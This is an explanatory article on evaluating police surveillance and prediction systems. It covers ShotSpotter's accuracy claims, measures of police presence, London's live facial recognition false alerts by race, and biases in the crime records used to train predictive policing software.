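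For this system, the addresses of alerts are more useful than the positions of microphones, because officers go to the address in the alert. Milwaukee's sensors produced 14,684 alerts in 2023 across about 11 square miles, an average of nearly four per square mile a day. *CJP's ShotSpotter Transparency Research Campaign*, from the Chicago Justice Project, seeks records of each alert and each emergency call about gunfire, including whether police found bullet casings or made an arrest. With these records, an evaluator could count fruitless police visits by neighbourhood and compare them with visits that began with a call from the public.

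### How ShotSpotter's accuracy figure was compiled

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, reports 97.63% accuracy for 2022, with false alerts making up 0.36% of the 270,367 alerts sent that year. These figures include an error only if a police client reports it and SoundThinking agrees, so an alert that sends officers to an empty street counts as correct by default.

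Clients appear to leave many errors unreported, based on New York's records. In June 2023, the NYPD responded to 940 alerts. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), found 47 to be something else, such as firecrackers (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). The 5% is about 14 times Edgeworth's false-alert rate, although one month in one city may be unusual. An unconfirmed alert may have been a real shooting, since a shooter can leave without hitting anyone and officers can miss a casing in the dark. If officers classified the other alerts correctly, the share of false alerts in June was between 5% and 87%.

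Edgeworth tested whether a few police forces that rarely report errors could have distorted the result. When it removed the forces with the lowest reporting rates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But this test compares forces with one another, so it would not detect the problem if nearly all of them report few of their false alerts. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) note that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime for 45,620 of 50,176 alerts in 2020 and the first half of 2021, and argue that customers' error reports cannot replace rigorous testing. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) criticises the company for largely failing to run validation tests or analyse error rates.

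New York's contract used a different formula: the number of alerts divided by the sum of the alerts and the known shootings that the system missed or dismissed. In Manhattan in February 2022, this gave 105 ÷ (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%, below the target of 90%. The formula measures misses reasonably well if police learn of the missed shootings, but false alerts raise the score. Another 100 alerts for firecrackers would have raised Manhattan's score to 205 ÷ 235, or 87%.

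SoundThinking (2024) replied that the auditors should instead have asked whether the system makes police aware of gunfire in real time, speeds up their response and saves lives. The auditors did find that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 98 seconds faster, on average, than emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. An evaluation should include that benefit, but residents still experienced 818 police visits without a confirmed shooting that month.

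### Measuring police presence from outside

Some systems travel with officers, such as face recognition on a police van or a patrol officer's phone. A map of where officers go would therefore show roughly where people are exposed to these systems, but few American police departments publish one. Researchers have found two ways to measure police presence without the departments' help.

In *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find marked police vehicles in 24.8 million images, taken in New York City in 2020 by ride-share drivers' dashboard cameras. About 1% of the images show such a vehicle. They limited the main analysis to the 20.8 million images from October and November because the earlier ones came mostly from Manhattan and Brooklyn.

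Drivers don't visit neighbourhoods in proportion to where people live, so the researchers reweighted the images. They estimated each racial group's exposure as

exposure = sum over all areas of (share of the group living in the area × share of the area's images showing a police vehicle)

If 70% of a group lived in areas where 2% of images showed a police vehicle, and 30% lived in areas where 1% did, the group's exposure would be 1.7%. The researchers also corrected for the model's mistakes and checked that it was about equally reliable in areas that differed in racial make-up and income. Without that check, differences in the model's errors could have been mistaken for differences in policing.

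In residential zones, Black and Hispanic New Yorkers had police exposure 1.08 times the city average, compared with 0.95 for White residents and 0.81 for Asian residents. People in the poorest quarter of areas had 1.19 times the average, and those in the richest quarter had 0.91. The images don't capture unmarked cars or officers on foot, and a police vehicle isn't always on patrol. Gramercy, the neighbourhood with the highest exposure, has a large police training centre.

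Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, tracked 9,833 likely patrol officers in 21 large US cities between February and November 2017. They started with anonymised location data from more than 50 million phones, and assumed that any phone inside a police station on at least five days in a month belonged to someone working there. To pick out patrol officers, they looked for phones that travelled from home to a station, moved around the city, and returned to the station before going home. They then added up the hours these phones spent in each neighbourhood of roughly 1,000 residents, excluding readings above 50 miles per hour.

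The estimated number of officers in each city had a correlation of 0.98 with official figures. This partly reflects city size, because any reasonable method would find more officers in New York than in a smaller city. For officers per resident, the correlation was 0.49. In a stronger check, the phones' home locations in New York had a correlation of 0.71 with official counts of where officers live.

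The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how much more time police spend in a neighbourhood when a group's share of its population is 10 percentage points higher.

| Group | All 21 cities together | Within the same city | Within the same city, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Hispanic | 5.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Asian | 3.7% | 3.0% | No clear difference |

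The adjustment accounts for population, income, education, the share of census forms that residents return (a proxy for community ties), the number of homicides, and the distance to the nearest one. Chen and colleagues chose homicides because police presence affects homicide records less than records of other crimes. After the adjustment, about two-thirds of the difference within cities remains for Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. This doesn't prove that police commanders or officers are biased, since homicides are rare and may be a poor guide to other reasons for sending police. But the researchers' conclusions changed little when they tried more years of homicide data and, in New York, residents' calls to the city's service line.

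Franchi and colleagues deliberately didn't adjust for crime. That is the right choice for counting exposure, because residents encounter the officers on their street whatever the reason for sending them. The adjusted figures are more useful to a city deciding whether to change its patrols. They also vary between cities, so an average for 21 cities is a poor substitute for local data. In Charlotte, North Carolina, differences in income, education and similar factors explained almost all of the gap between the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents and those with the most White residents. In Austin, Texas, race explained more of the remaining variation.

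In both studies, police spend more time around Black and Hispanic residents. The results differ for Asian residents, who have the lowest exposure in the dashcam study but more exposure than White residents in the unadjusted phone data. The studies cover different cities and years, and one counts vehicles while the other counts officers. An evaluator who needs a figure for Asian residents of a particular city should not rely on either study alone.

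### Choosing the denominator

A rate of harm depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose face recognition cameras in a town lead police to mistakenly search 12 members of group A and 12 of group B in a year. Group A is smaller, but its members are more likely to use the street with the cameras, and use it more often.

| Denominator | Group A | Group B | Searches, group A | Searches, group B | Rate for A relative to B |
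|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20,000 | 80,000 | 6 per 10,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 | 4 times |
| Different passers-by | 8,000 | 16,000 | 15 per 10,000 | 7.5 per 10,000 | 2 times |
| Scans | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 | Equal |
| Mistaken stops | 40 | 24 | 30 per 100 | 50 per 100 | 0.6 times |

All four comparisons are correct. The rate per scan is the closest to a benchmark's error rate and helps to show whether the software and officers together treat each pass alike, but it doesn't reflect that members of A pass more often. The rate per passer-by does, and is the best guide to the risk for someone who uses the street. The rate per resident shows the burden on each community, including people who never go there.

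The rate per stop makes group A look better off, but only because officers stop its members more often. A similar problem appears in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017), which covers more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 US states. Officers stopped Hispanic drivers less often than White drivers, relative to each group's share of the driving-age population. Once stopped, Hispanic drivers were more likely to be ticketed, searched or arrested. An evaluator could conclude that Hispanic drivers were better off than White drivers from the population-based stop rate alone, or worse off from the per-stop rates alone.

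Resident counts are easy to get from a census, but they are a poor measure of who is present in places with many visitors. In the dashcam study, the gap in police exposure between the most and least exposed racial groups was 34% in residential zones and 19% across all zones. Including all zones changed the comparison by income even more. Residents of the richest areas went from having the lowest exposure to the highest, probably because of heavily policed business districts, where many of the people who see the police vehicles live elsewhere. Phone data can give a better estimate of who is present. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024) use it instead of resident counts to estimate racial bias in New York police stops.

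To choose among these denominators, someone would need to know how many faces each store's cameras scanned and how many different customers those faces belonged to. Rite Aid's records included neither number. An organisation can count scans automatically, but using the cameras to count different people would mean recognising and remembering everyone who comes in, which is itself a form of surveillance. A survey of a few hundred customers is usually a better way to estimate how many different people were scanned.

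## Calculate the expected harm by place and group

For a system used at several sites, an evaluator can multiply exposure, flag rate and cost at each site and add up the results:

harm to a group = sum over all sites of (exposures × flag rate × average cost of a flag)

All three quantities can vary by site and group. It helps to calculate the expected harm separately for false alerts and correct ones, because someone stopped by mistake and a wanted person stopped on purpose face different harms.

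Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have a false-alert rate of 1 in 10,000 scans. Cameras scan each member of group A 50 times a year and each member of group B five times. That makes 500,000 scans of group A and 50,000 of group B, so the expected number of false alerts a year is 50 for group A and five for group B.

The harm each false alert does can widen or narrow the gap between groups. Group A has ten times as many false alerts as group B, but if each one takes five minutes of an A member's time and half an hour of a B member's, A loses 250 minutes in the year and B loses 150.

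### London's figures

The Metropolitan Police's first annual report on live facial recognition covers 11 September 2024 to 10 September 2025. In late August, the force's web page on facial recognition listed no 2026 edition. The figures in the 2026 column below are totals from the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log with one row per deployment that runs to 16 October.

| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to mid-October 2026 |
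|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | 3.15 million | 4.65 million |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Faces per false alert | 315,000 | 273,000 |
| Arrests | 962 | About 1,500 |

The flag rate in the formula has to come from figures like these, because the test result would be far off. The National Physical Laboratory found that the force's NEC software falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 images, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. At that rate, 3.15 million faces would have produced 525 false alerts. The force's higher threshold probably explains much of the difference. It typically uses 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, and the laboratory recorded no false alerts at that setting.

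A single rate for the whole city is also too simple. In 2026, the 99 deployments that scanned fewer than 10,000 faces each accounted for about 15% of the faces but seven of the 17 false alerts. That is one false alert per 97,000 faces, compared with one per 397,000 on the busier deployments. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, although the cut-off of 10,000 is arbitrary. Alerts of all kinds were about twice as common per face on the quieter deployments. This may be because people in a dense crowd hide one another's faces, or because the software counts a slow-moving person several times.

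For most people, the risk of a false alert is small. At the city's average rate, someone who passed the cameras on Croydon's high street once during each of the 30 deployments there in 2026 would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of a false alert. But people who look like someone on the watchlist run a much higher risk each time they pass, and a group average doesn't show this.

### Eight false alerts in ten

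Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged during the period the annual report covered were Black. According to the BBC, the force responded that the sample was very small and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". In that statement, the force did not name a statistical test or the population it compared the ten people with.

If the system treated every passing face alike, Black people's share of the false alerts would, on average, equal their share of the faces scanned. Nobody outside the force can look up that share. The deployment log has no column for ethnicity, and the software immediately deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't match. The best an evaluator can do is try several values. If Black people account for a share *p* of the scans, and the ten alerts are independent, the chance that eight or more involve Black people is

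45*p*^8(1 − *p*)^2 + 10*p*^9(1 − *p*) + *p*^10

The table starts with 13.5%, the Black share of London's population according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*. The last two columns compare Black Londoners with all other Londoners, assuming that everyone who passed the cameras lives in the city.

| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more in 10 | Scans per resident, relative to others | False alerts per scan, relative to others |
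|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | About 1 in 260,000 | Equal | 26 times |
| 30% | 0.2% | 2.7 times | 9.3 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 4.3 times | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 6.4 times | 4 times |

The imbalance is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided) unless Black people made up at least 44% of the faces scanned. That seems unlikely, because Thornton Heath in Croydon, one of the areas that campaigners single out for its large Black population, is 40% Black, and many of the scans took place among shoppers and tourists in central London. If the force compared the racial makeup of the false alerts with that of the crowd, its statement is probably wrong. It may have made a different comparison, in which case it should say which one.

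The last two columns multiply to about 26 in every row because Black Londoners had about 26 times as many false alerts per resident as other Londoners. The unknown share of scans affects only how much of that difference comes from exposure and how much from what happens after a face reaches the camera. The figure is very imprecise because it is based on ten alerts. The 95% confidence interval for the Black share of false alerts is 44% to 97%, and even 44% would mean about five times as many false alerts per resident.

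These calculations assume the alerts are independent, which may not be true. One poor photograph can set off many alerts, as it did at Rite Aid, so a few pictures on the watchlist could account for several of the eight. The force is also right that ten alerts is a small sample, but that makes a real difference hard to detect. If 30% of scans were of Black people and the system falsely flagged them at twice the rate of others, a test on ten alerts would find a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time.

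The force gave the ethnicity of the ten people, so it could presumably do the same for the 17 wrongly flagged in 2026, which would nearly triple the sample.

### Software or watchlist

The software is one possible cause of the imbalance. In the laboratory's test, it made one false match at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64, according to ID Tech, a trade news site. Zero false matches can't show whether groups differ. ID Tech nevertheless takes the result to rule out bias, and Kaya Comer-Schwartz, London's Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, wrote in April 2026 that the test gave assurance about bias at the force's threshold. At 0.58 and 0.56, where the software made more mistakes, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or White volunteers had a false match, as Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* explains. Pete Fussey, a professor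 who has advised the British government and the United Nations on police face recognition, told Biometric Update that the laboratory's report doesn't support the force's claims that there is no bias.

The watchlist is another, since a list with many Black faces would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software worked equally well for everyone. A campaigner at Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner, a local news site, that the force's lists disproportionately include ethnic minorities. The force can't confirm or refute this from its records. In *Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.24.037413, the Metropolitan Police said it holds no breakdown of its lists by age, gender or ethnicity because it deletes each list within 24 hours of a deployment. It could count the people in each group before deleting the list and keep only the totals.

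Such a count might not need repeating for every deployment. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the force seems to add names to a standing list instead of choosing people likely to be near each site. The 2026 log fits her argument. On 6 January, the lists for Ilford and Harrow, on opposite sides of London, held 16,843 and 16,834 images. By mid-October the lists had grown to about 18,500 images, which by itself would raise the false-alert rate by about 10%.

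### Where the deployments took place

Green Party researchers tried to measure exposure using the locations of facial recognition deployments. By their count, 92 of the force's 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas where the Black share of residents was above the London average (London Assembly, *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place*, 2025).

Whether 51% is high depends on what share of areas are above that average, which the researchers don't report. If half are, random placement would put about 90 of the 180 deployments there, so 92 would be unremarkable. If 40% are, random placement would put about 72 there, and 92 or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The second case is probably closer, because a few areas with very large Black populations, such as Thornton Heath, raise the average above the level of a typical area. An analyst could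 find the actual share from census figures in an afternoon.

Random placement is a poor comparison because no police force would put a camera van on a quiet residential street. Comparing the chosen sites with other busy high streets and stations would be a better way to assess the force's choices. Police also return to the same places, so the 180 deployments reflect far fewer than 180 separate decisions, and the 0.2% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

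The result also depends on which group's share of the population is measured. South West Londoner reports that almost half of deployments in 2025 were in wards with an above-average share of Black residents, a slightly smaller proportion than in 2024. But Garbett counts 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025, or 63%, in wards with a below-average share of White residents, up from 56% between 2020 and 2024.

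The 2024 locations were approximate because the researchers worked out postcodes and wards from the force's borough data. The force had not provided the more precise locations that Garbett requested. The 2026 log lists streets and often junctions, so a new count could be more exact.

Even exact locations would show only who lives near a camera. Westminster has had 37 deployments per 100,000 residents since 2020, the highest rate in London by Garbett's count, but many of the people on Oxford Street live somewhere else. Deployments also differ greatly in size. In 2026, the cameras scanned 1,699 faces on one August day in Leytonstone and 55,970 on an April day at Tottenham Court Road, and the Green Party's method would count each as one deployment. Campbell-Lange reported in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’* that more than a million faces passed the cameras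 in Westminster during 34 deployments in 2025. Westminster had about 15% of that year's deployments but nearly 30% of the faces.

Street surveys at each site would give a better estimate. Until someone does them, the count of 92 is weak evidence that Black Londoners are more exposed, and it can't show how much more.

The Metropolitan Police told Computer Weekly that they base each deployment on intelligence about threat, harm and risk. Most are in what the force calls crime hotspots, areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area. These reasons may justify the choice of site but, as with police patrols, they don't change anyone's exposure.

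Evaluators can do the same calculation before a system is deployed. The force plans to use cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). If it runs 24 operations there, as in the Croydon pilot, and scans 30,000 faces each time, as in Westminster in 2025, it will make 720,000 scans. At the average false alert rate for 2026, those scans would produce two or three false alerts.

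### The cost of a false alert

In February 2024, the cameras wrongly matched the campaigner Shaun Thompson, and officers stopped him outside London Bridge station as he went home from volunteering with a youth safety group. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in the High Court, which ruled for the police.

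Most false alerts do much less harm than Thompson's. In 2024–25, officers spoke for under five minutes to each of the six wrongly flagged people they stopped, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. Together, the six lost less than half an hour, about as much as Thompson lost alone. One more stop like his would have roughly doubled the year's total, so an average based on a few short stops can be badly wrong.

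Those times come from the police. The Mayor of London told Garbett that officers don't have to make a record when they stop and speak to someone, whether or not a camera prompted the stop. Without records of how long each stop lasted and what officers asked for, an evaluator would have to interview the people stopped.

Minutes are also a crude measure of harm. The *Q4 2526 Public Voice results pack* from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime reports a survey in which Black Londoners were less likely than others to answer positively on many measures of trust in the police. A five-minute stop may well be more distressing for someone who expects to be treated unfairly, so the evaluator should allow the harm assigned to a flag to differ by group as well as by site. The survey doesn't measure how large that difference is.

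### The cost of correct alerts and of scanning everyone

Nearly all alerts are correct, so false alerts account for very few of the stops. Of the 2,878 alerts in the 2026 log, about half led to an arrest, 11% to some other outcome, and 36% (1,050) to no action. The log has about 60 alerts with no action for every false alert. Garbett counts 925 cases of no action in 2025 and describes them all as stops, though officers may have decided not to approach the person in some of them.

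Some of these people are on the list because a court has put conditions on them. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. The other 27 lost time and may have been embarrassed in front of a crowd. A supporter of the cameras would reply that they are meant to check on such offenders, and that people who expect checks are more likely to comply. An evaluator can report the number of these stops by group without deciding who is right, but should not count them as errors.

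Arrests need similar care. The police want the system to produce them, but an arrest harms the person arrested and does little for the public if it leads to no charge or caution. By the force's count at the time of the High Court ruling, the cameras had led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and to more than 1,400 charges or cautions. About a third of the arrests had therefore led to neither, although some of those cases may still have been open.

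Everyone else who passes is scanned and walks on. Chris Philp, Croydon's Conservative MP, told Computer Weekly that this raises no legitimate privacy concerns because the software deletes the images at once. Garbett compares it to giving fingerprints to go shopping. Their disagreement greatly affects the total harm, because there were 315,000 scans for every false alert in 2024–25. Someone who considers a false alert 100,000 times as bad as a scan would still attribute about three-quarters of the combined harm to scanning, while someone who agrees with Philp would attribute none of it. An evaluator should therefore report the number of scans separately, instead of deciding how harmful each scan is and hiding that judgment in a total.

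How much people benefit from a scan also depends on the site. Liang reports that the British Transport Police's station trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. In Croydon in 2026, the Metropolitan Police made one arrest for about every 2,600 faces scanned.

Some of the harm of scanning falls on people who stay away to avoid the cameras. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel found that younger people and those from Asian, Black and Mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would avoid events with live facial recognition. Deployment logs don't include people who stay away. To count them, an evaluator would need to compare attendance at similar events with and without cameras, or at least ask people in the area whether they have changed where they go.

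## Ask what the crime records measure

The crime rates that guide the Metropolitan Police's choice of camera sites come from police records. Developers of crime-prediction software use such records twice, first to train the software and then to score it. If the records miss more offences in some places than in others, the software will learn a distorted map of crime but can still score well.

### From an offence to a record

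The police learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it, or when an officer discovers it on patrol or during a search. An officer then has to write it down as a crime. Offences that get through both steps make up recorded offending, which can differ greatly from the offences people actually committed.

Sociologists were studying these steps by the 1960s. In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*, Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) distinguished what leads people to break rules from how organisations produce a rate of rule-breaking. They argued that a crime rate results from decisions by neighbours, officers and officials about what to treat as a crime, so the rate leaves out any act that none of them treats as a crime. In a paper for the American Statistical Association's 1965 meetings, Wheeler also described offenders' behaviour as only one element of a crime rate.

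Kitsuse and Cicourel wanted researchers to study the rates as a product of these organisations. An evaluator also has to use the same numbers to estimate actual offending, however imperfectly, because a city that sends patrols to the wrong streets leaves victims elsewhere unprotected.

Even when someone calls the police, officers may not write an official report. *Production of Crime Rates* (Black, 1972) draws on observations of routine encounters between police and the public in three cities. Whether officers wrote a report depended on how serious the complaint was, whether the complainant wanted action, and how closely the complainant knew the suspect. It also depended on the complainant's social class and how respectfully they treated the officer. Black found no evidence of racial discrimination in these decisions.

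### Which records depend most on patrols

Patrols have little effect on the number of homicides in police records, because police learn of almost every homicide whether or not an officer was nearby. Drug possession, by contrast, usually has no victim to report it, so most records of it exist because an officer searched someone.

The table ranks some common offences between these extremes. The reporting rates are averages from victim surveys in 26 large American cities between 1971 and 1975, which Levitt analysed in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (1998). The last column is a judgement based on how cases usually begin.

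| Offence | How police usually learn of it | Share that victims reported | Effect of patrols on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Someone reports a death | Nearly all | Very small |
| Car theft | The owner reports it, often for insurance | 74% | Small |
| Burglary | The victim reports it | 53% | Small |
| Robbery | The victim reports it | 52% | Small to moderate |
| Simple assault | A victim or witness calls, or an officer sees it | 33% | Moderate |
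| Public drinking and disorder | An officer sees it, or a resident complains | No figure | Large |
| Drug possession | An officer searches someone | No figure | Very large |

Drug records can be misleading about people as well as places. Franchi and colleagues point out that police arrest Black Americans for marijuana use far more often than White Americans, although surveys of drug use don't show the same disparity.

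### Two areas with the same amount of crime

Suppose people commit 100 drug offences a year in each of two areas. Police patrol area A more heavily than area B, and detect 30% of the offences in A but 10% in B. The records will show 30 offences in A and 10 in B. A model that predicts these records perfectly will rate A three times as risky as B and get full marks on any test that uses the records as the correct answers.

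The ratio of recorded crimes in two areas is the ratio of their offences multiplied by the ratio of their detection rates. If area B had 200 offences, it would have twice as much crime as A but only 20 records, so the model would still rank it as safer. B would need 300 offences for the model to rate the two areas as equally risky.

Victims' reports make the distortion smaller. Suppose instead that the 100 offences in each area are assaults, that victims report half of them, and that patrols detect 30% of the rest in A and 10% in B. The records will show 65 assaults in A and 55 in B, so A will look 1.2 times as risky as B, instead of three times.

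The same problem affects tools that score individuals, such as COMPAS. If two people commit equally many offences but one lives where arrest is three times as likely, a tool trained on arrests will give that person a higher score. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, note that such a tool may look fair when judged against re-arrest but be unfair by the same measure when judged against reoffending.

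Changing a model's inputs doesn't correct the crime records. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) studies patrol software sold by SoundThinking, where two of the researchers work. The team removed inputs strongly correlated with race or ethnicity, such as the local poverty rate. In four police agencies, the software's accuracy hardly changed. But the team measured accuracy against recorded crime, so the result can't show whether the predictions moved closer to actual offending.

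SoundThinking also trains the software mostly on serious offences that victims usually report. This is a better remedy because it excludes most of the drug and disorder offences that officers find for themselves. If those offences stay in the data, updating a model on its own results can make the initial error grow, as researchers showed in a simulation of drug policing in Oakland.

### What additional police do to the records

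More police could raise recorded crime even for offences that victims report, if victims become more willing to call or officers record more of the calls. Levitt looked for this effect in three ways.

He first compared the 26 cities in the victim surveys, which covered about 10,000 households in each city. In cities with 10% more officers per resident, victims reported about 1% more of their robberies, which would mean a reporting rate of 52.6% instead of 52%. The estimates for the other offences were mostly positive but could have been due to chance. He then used national surveys from 1973 to 1991, which gave the size of each victim's city but not its name. In these surveys, 10% more officers was associated with 1.2% to 1.9% more reporting, which could also have been due to chance.

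Levitt's third comparison used murder as a baseline. If extra officers reduce murders and burglaries by the same percentage, the ratio of recorded burglaries to murders should stay the same unless reporting or recording changes. Across 59 large cities from the early 1970s to 1992, a 10% increase in officers went with a 4% rise in this ratio for burglary and a 3% rise for assault. The ratio for car theft barely changed, as expected, since owners already report car thefts for insurance. But if police deter murder better than burglary, some of the apparent rise in reporting isn't real.

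Levitt averaged the three approaches and estimated that each additional officer leads to about five more index crimes being recorded each year. Index crimes are the serious offences that the FBI uses to track crime, such as murder, robbery, burglary and theft. Levitt described the evidence as "by no means overwhelming", and much of it is now 50 years old.

The effect of police on offending seems to be larger. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, studied 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018. Cities may hire officers because crime is rising, which would make police look ineffective in a simple comparison. To address this, one of the study's two methods used changes in police numbers that came from federal hiring grants. The other used a second count of officers to correct for errors in the first count. The ranges in the table cover both methods.

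| Outcome | Change for each additional officer |
|---|---|
| Homicides | 0.06 to 0.1 fewer |
| Recorded index crimes | 18 to 24 fewer |
| Arrests for index crimes | 1.0 to 1.6 fewer |
| Arrests for low-level offences | 7 to 22 more |

After a city hired more police officers, a model trained on index crimes would rate it as safer, while a model trained on low-level arrests would rate it as more dangerous. Most of the extra low-level arrests were for drug possession and breaking liquor laws. For these offences, the increase in arrests per resident was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people as for White people. The reduction in homicides per resident was also about twice as large for Black people.

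If Levitt's estimate still holds, the true fall in index crimes is larger than the records show. Adding back the five extra records would raise the fall from 18–24 crimes per officer to 23–29. This is a rough calculation, since the two studies cover different cities and periods.

The arrest figures support the same conclusion. These cities recorded about 5.7 index crimes for every index-crime arrest, so if arrests had fallen in proportion to crime, they would have dropped by three or four for each extra officer. They fell by no more than 1.6. Police may have made arrests for a larger share of the remaining crimes, or the extra officers may have mainly prevented thefts, which rarely lead to an arrest.

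### Records that begin with a search or a stop

Where officers patrol and whom they choose to search both affect which drug offences they discover. Vomfell and Stewart separated these two effects in *Officer bias, over-patrolling, and ethnic disparities in stop and search* (2021), using 36,028 searches by 1,194 officers in the West Midlands of England between 2014 and 2018. They compared the people each officer searched with the residents of the areas that officer patrolled, and compared those areas with the whole region.

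| Comparison | Black people | Asian people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all searches, relative to share of the region's population | 2.79 times | 1.26 times |
| Share of the typical officer's searches, relative to the areas patrolled | 1.78 times | About equal |
| Share of residents in the areas patrolled, relative to the region | 1.37 times | 1.16 times |

Multiplying the last two rows gives only roughly the figure in the first, because those two rows describe the median officer and some officers search far more people than others. If commanders had spread patrols in proportion to each group's population and officers had otherwise behaved the same, Black people would still have been searched at about twice the rate their share of the population would suggest (2.79 ÷ 1.37). Moving patrols would therefore correct only part of the disparity in the records. Patrol locations explain much more of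 the disparity for Asian people, although the average combines officers who searched them too often with others who searched them too rarely.

Vomfell and Stewart used census figures for the residents of each area, who may differ from the people on its streets. They also caution that such a disparity is not the same as discrimination. Still, an evaluator who used search records to decide which group carries more drugs would be measuring officers' choices as well as people's behaviour.

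Records that begin with a stop can hide bias completely. Suppose officers see 100 White people and 100 Black people who behave in the same way, with ten in each group committing a violent crime. The officers stop only the ten White people who commit a violent crime, but they stop 50 Black people, including the ten who do. They use force on half of the people they stop in each group. The stop records show the same rate of force for both groups, 50%, but the officers used force on 5% of all the White people they saw and 25% of all the Black people.

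Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, estimated the size of this problem in New York police records from 2003 to 2013. They estimated that officers handcuffed about 56,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, compared with about 10,000 when they ignored bias in whom officers chose to stop. Correcting for that bias also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. The estimated number for any use of officers' hands rose from 75,000 to 307,000.

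The corrected numbers depend on an assumption about what share of the stops would not have happened if the person had been White. Knox and colleagues set this share at roughly a third, based on earlier research. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, report that a coding error led them to use 35% for Black people instead of the stated 32%, which changes the results only slightly. A much lower share would change them more, and stop records alone can't show what the right share is.

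Better data would cover everyone the officers saw. Knox and colleagues suggest highway cameras, which already record every passing car in many places. Logs from live facial recognition cameras would have a similar advantage if they included ethnicity.

### Where other evidence supports the records

Recorded crime differs between areas partly because crime itself does. In the surveys of 26 cities, residents told interviewers about robberies whether or not they had told the police. The rate ranged from 10 to 32 robberies per 1,000 residents, and police recording can't explain that roughly threefold difference. Wilson and Boland, in *The Effect of the Police on Crime*, used victim surveys as a similar check. In cities where police made more arrests for each robbery, residents told interviewers about fewer serious robberies, as studies of police records had also found.

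Victim surveys rarely include enough people to compare neighbourhoods, but homicide records can help. In the cities that Chalfin and colleagues studied, Black residents were about four times as likely as White residents to be killed. Emergency calls map crime in more detail, and residents make them whether or not an officer is nearby. A neighbourhood with many homicides and many calls about violence is very likely to be a real hotspot, even if its drug records exaggerate how much it differs from other places.

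Some researchers consider arrests for violent crime a fair measure of offending, and Fogliato and colleagues set out three reasons. First, the racial make-up of violent offenders, as described by victims, roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Second, earlier studies found that police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than White offenders for the same type of violent crime, the opposite of what one would expect if bias inflated arrests of Black people. Third, officers have less discretion over arrests for violence than over arrests for minor offences.

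Fogliato and colleagues tested this view with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each involving one victim and one offender. The records include the offender's race, usually from the victim's account, even when police arrested nobody.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
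| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Murder arrests come closest to tracking offending, because the share of offenders arrested is high and similar for both groups. For rape the share is also similar, but nearly three-quarters of offenders in the records avoided arrest, so a tool trained on arrests would severely underestimate the risk of another rape. Robbery arrests track offending poorly because the share arrested is low and differs between the groups.

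Much of the racial gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. If both areas had the same number of assaults, a model trained on arrests would rate Nashville about twice as dangerous as Memphis. Here the records understate crime in the area with more Black offenders, whereas drug records tend to exaggerate it.

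Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into investigating assaults on Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find a suspect. The data can't show which is right. Some police agencies may also leave out incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are.

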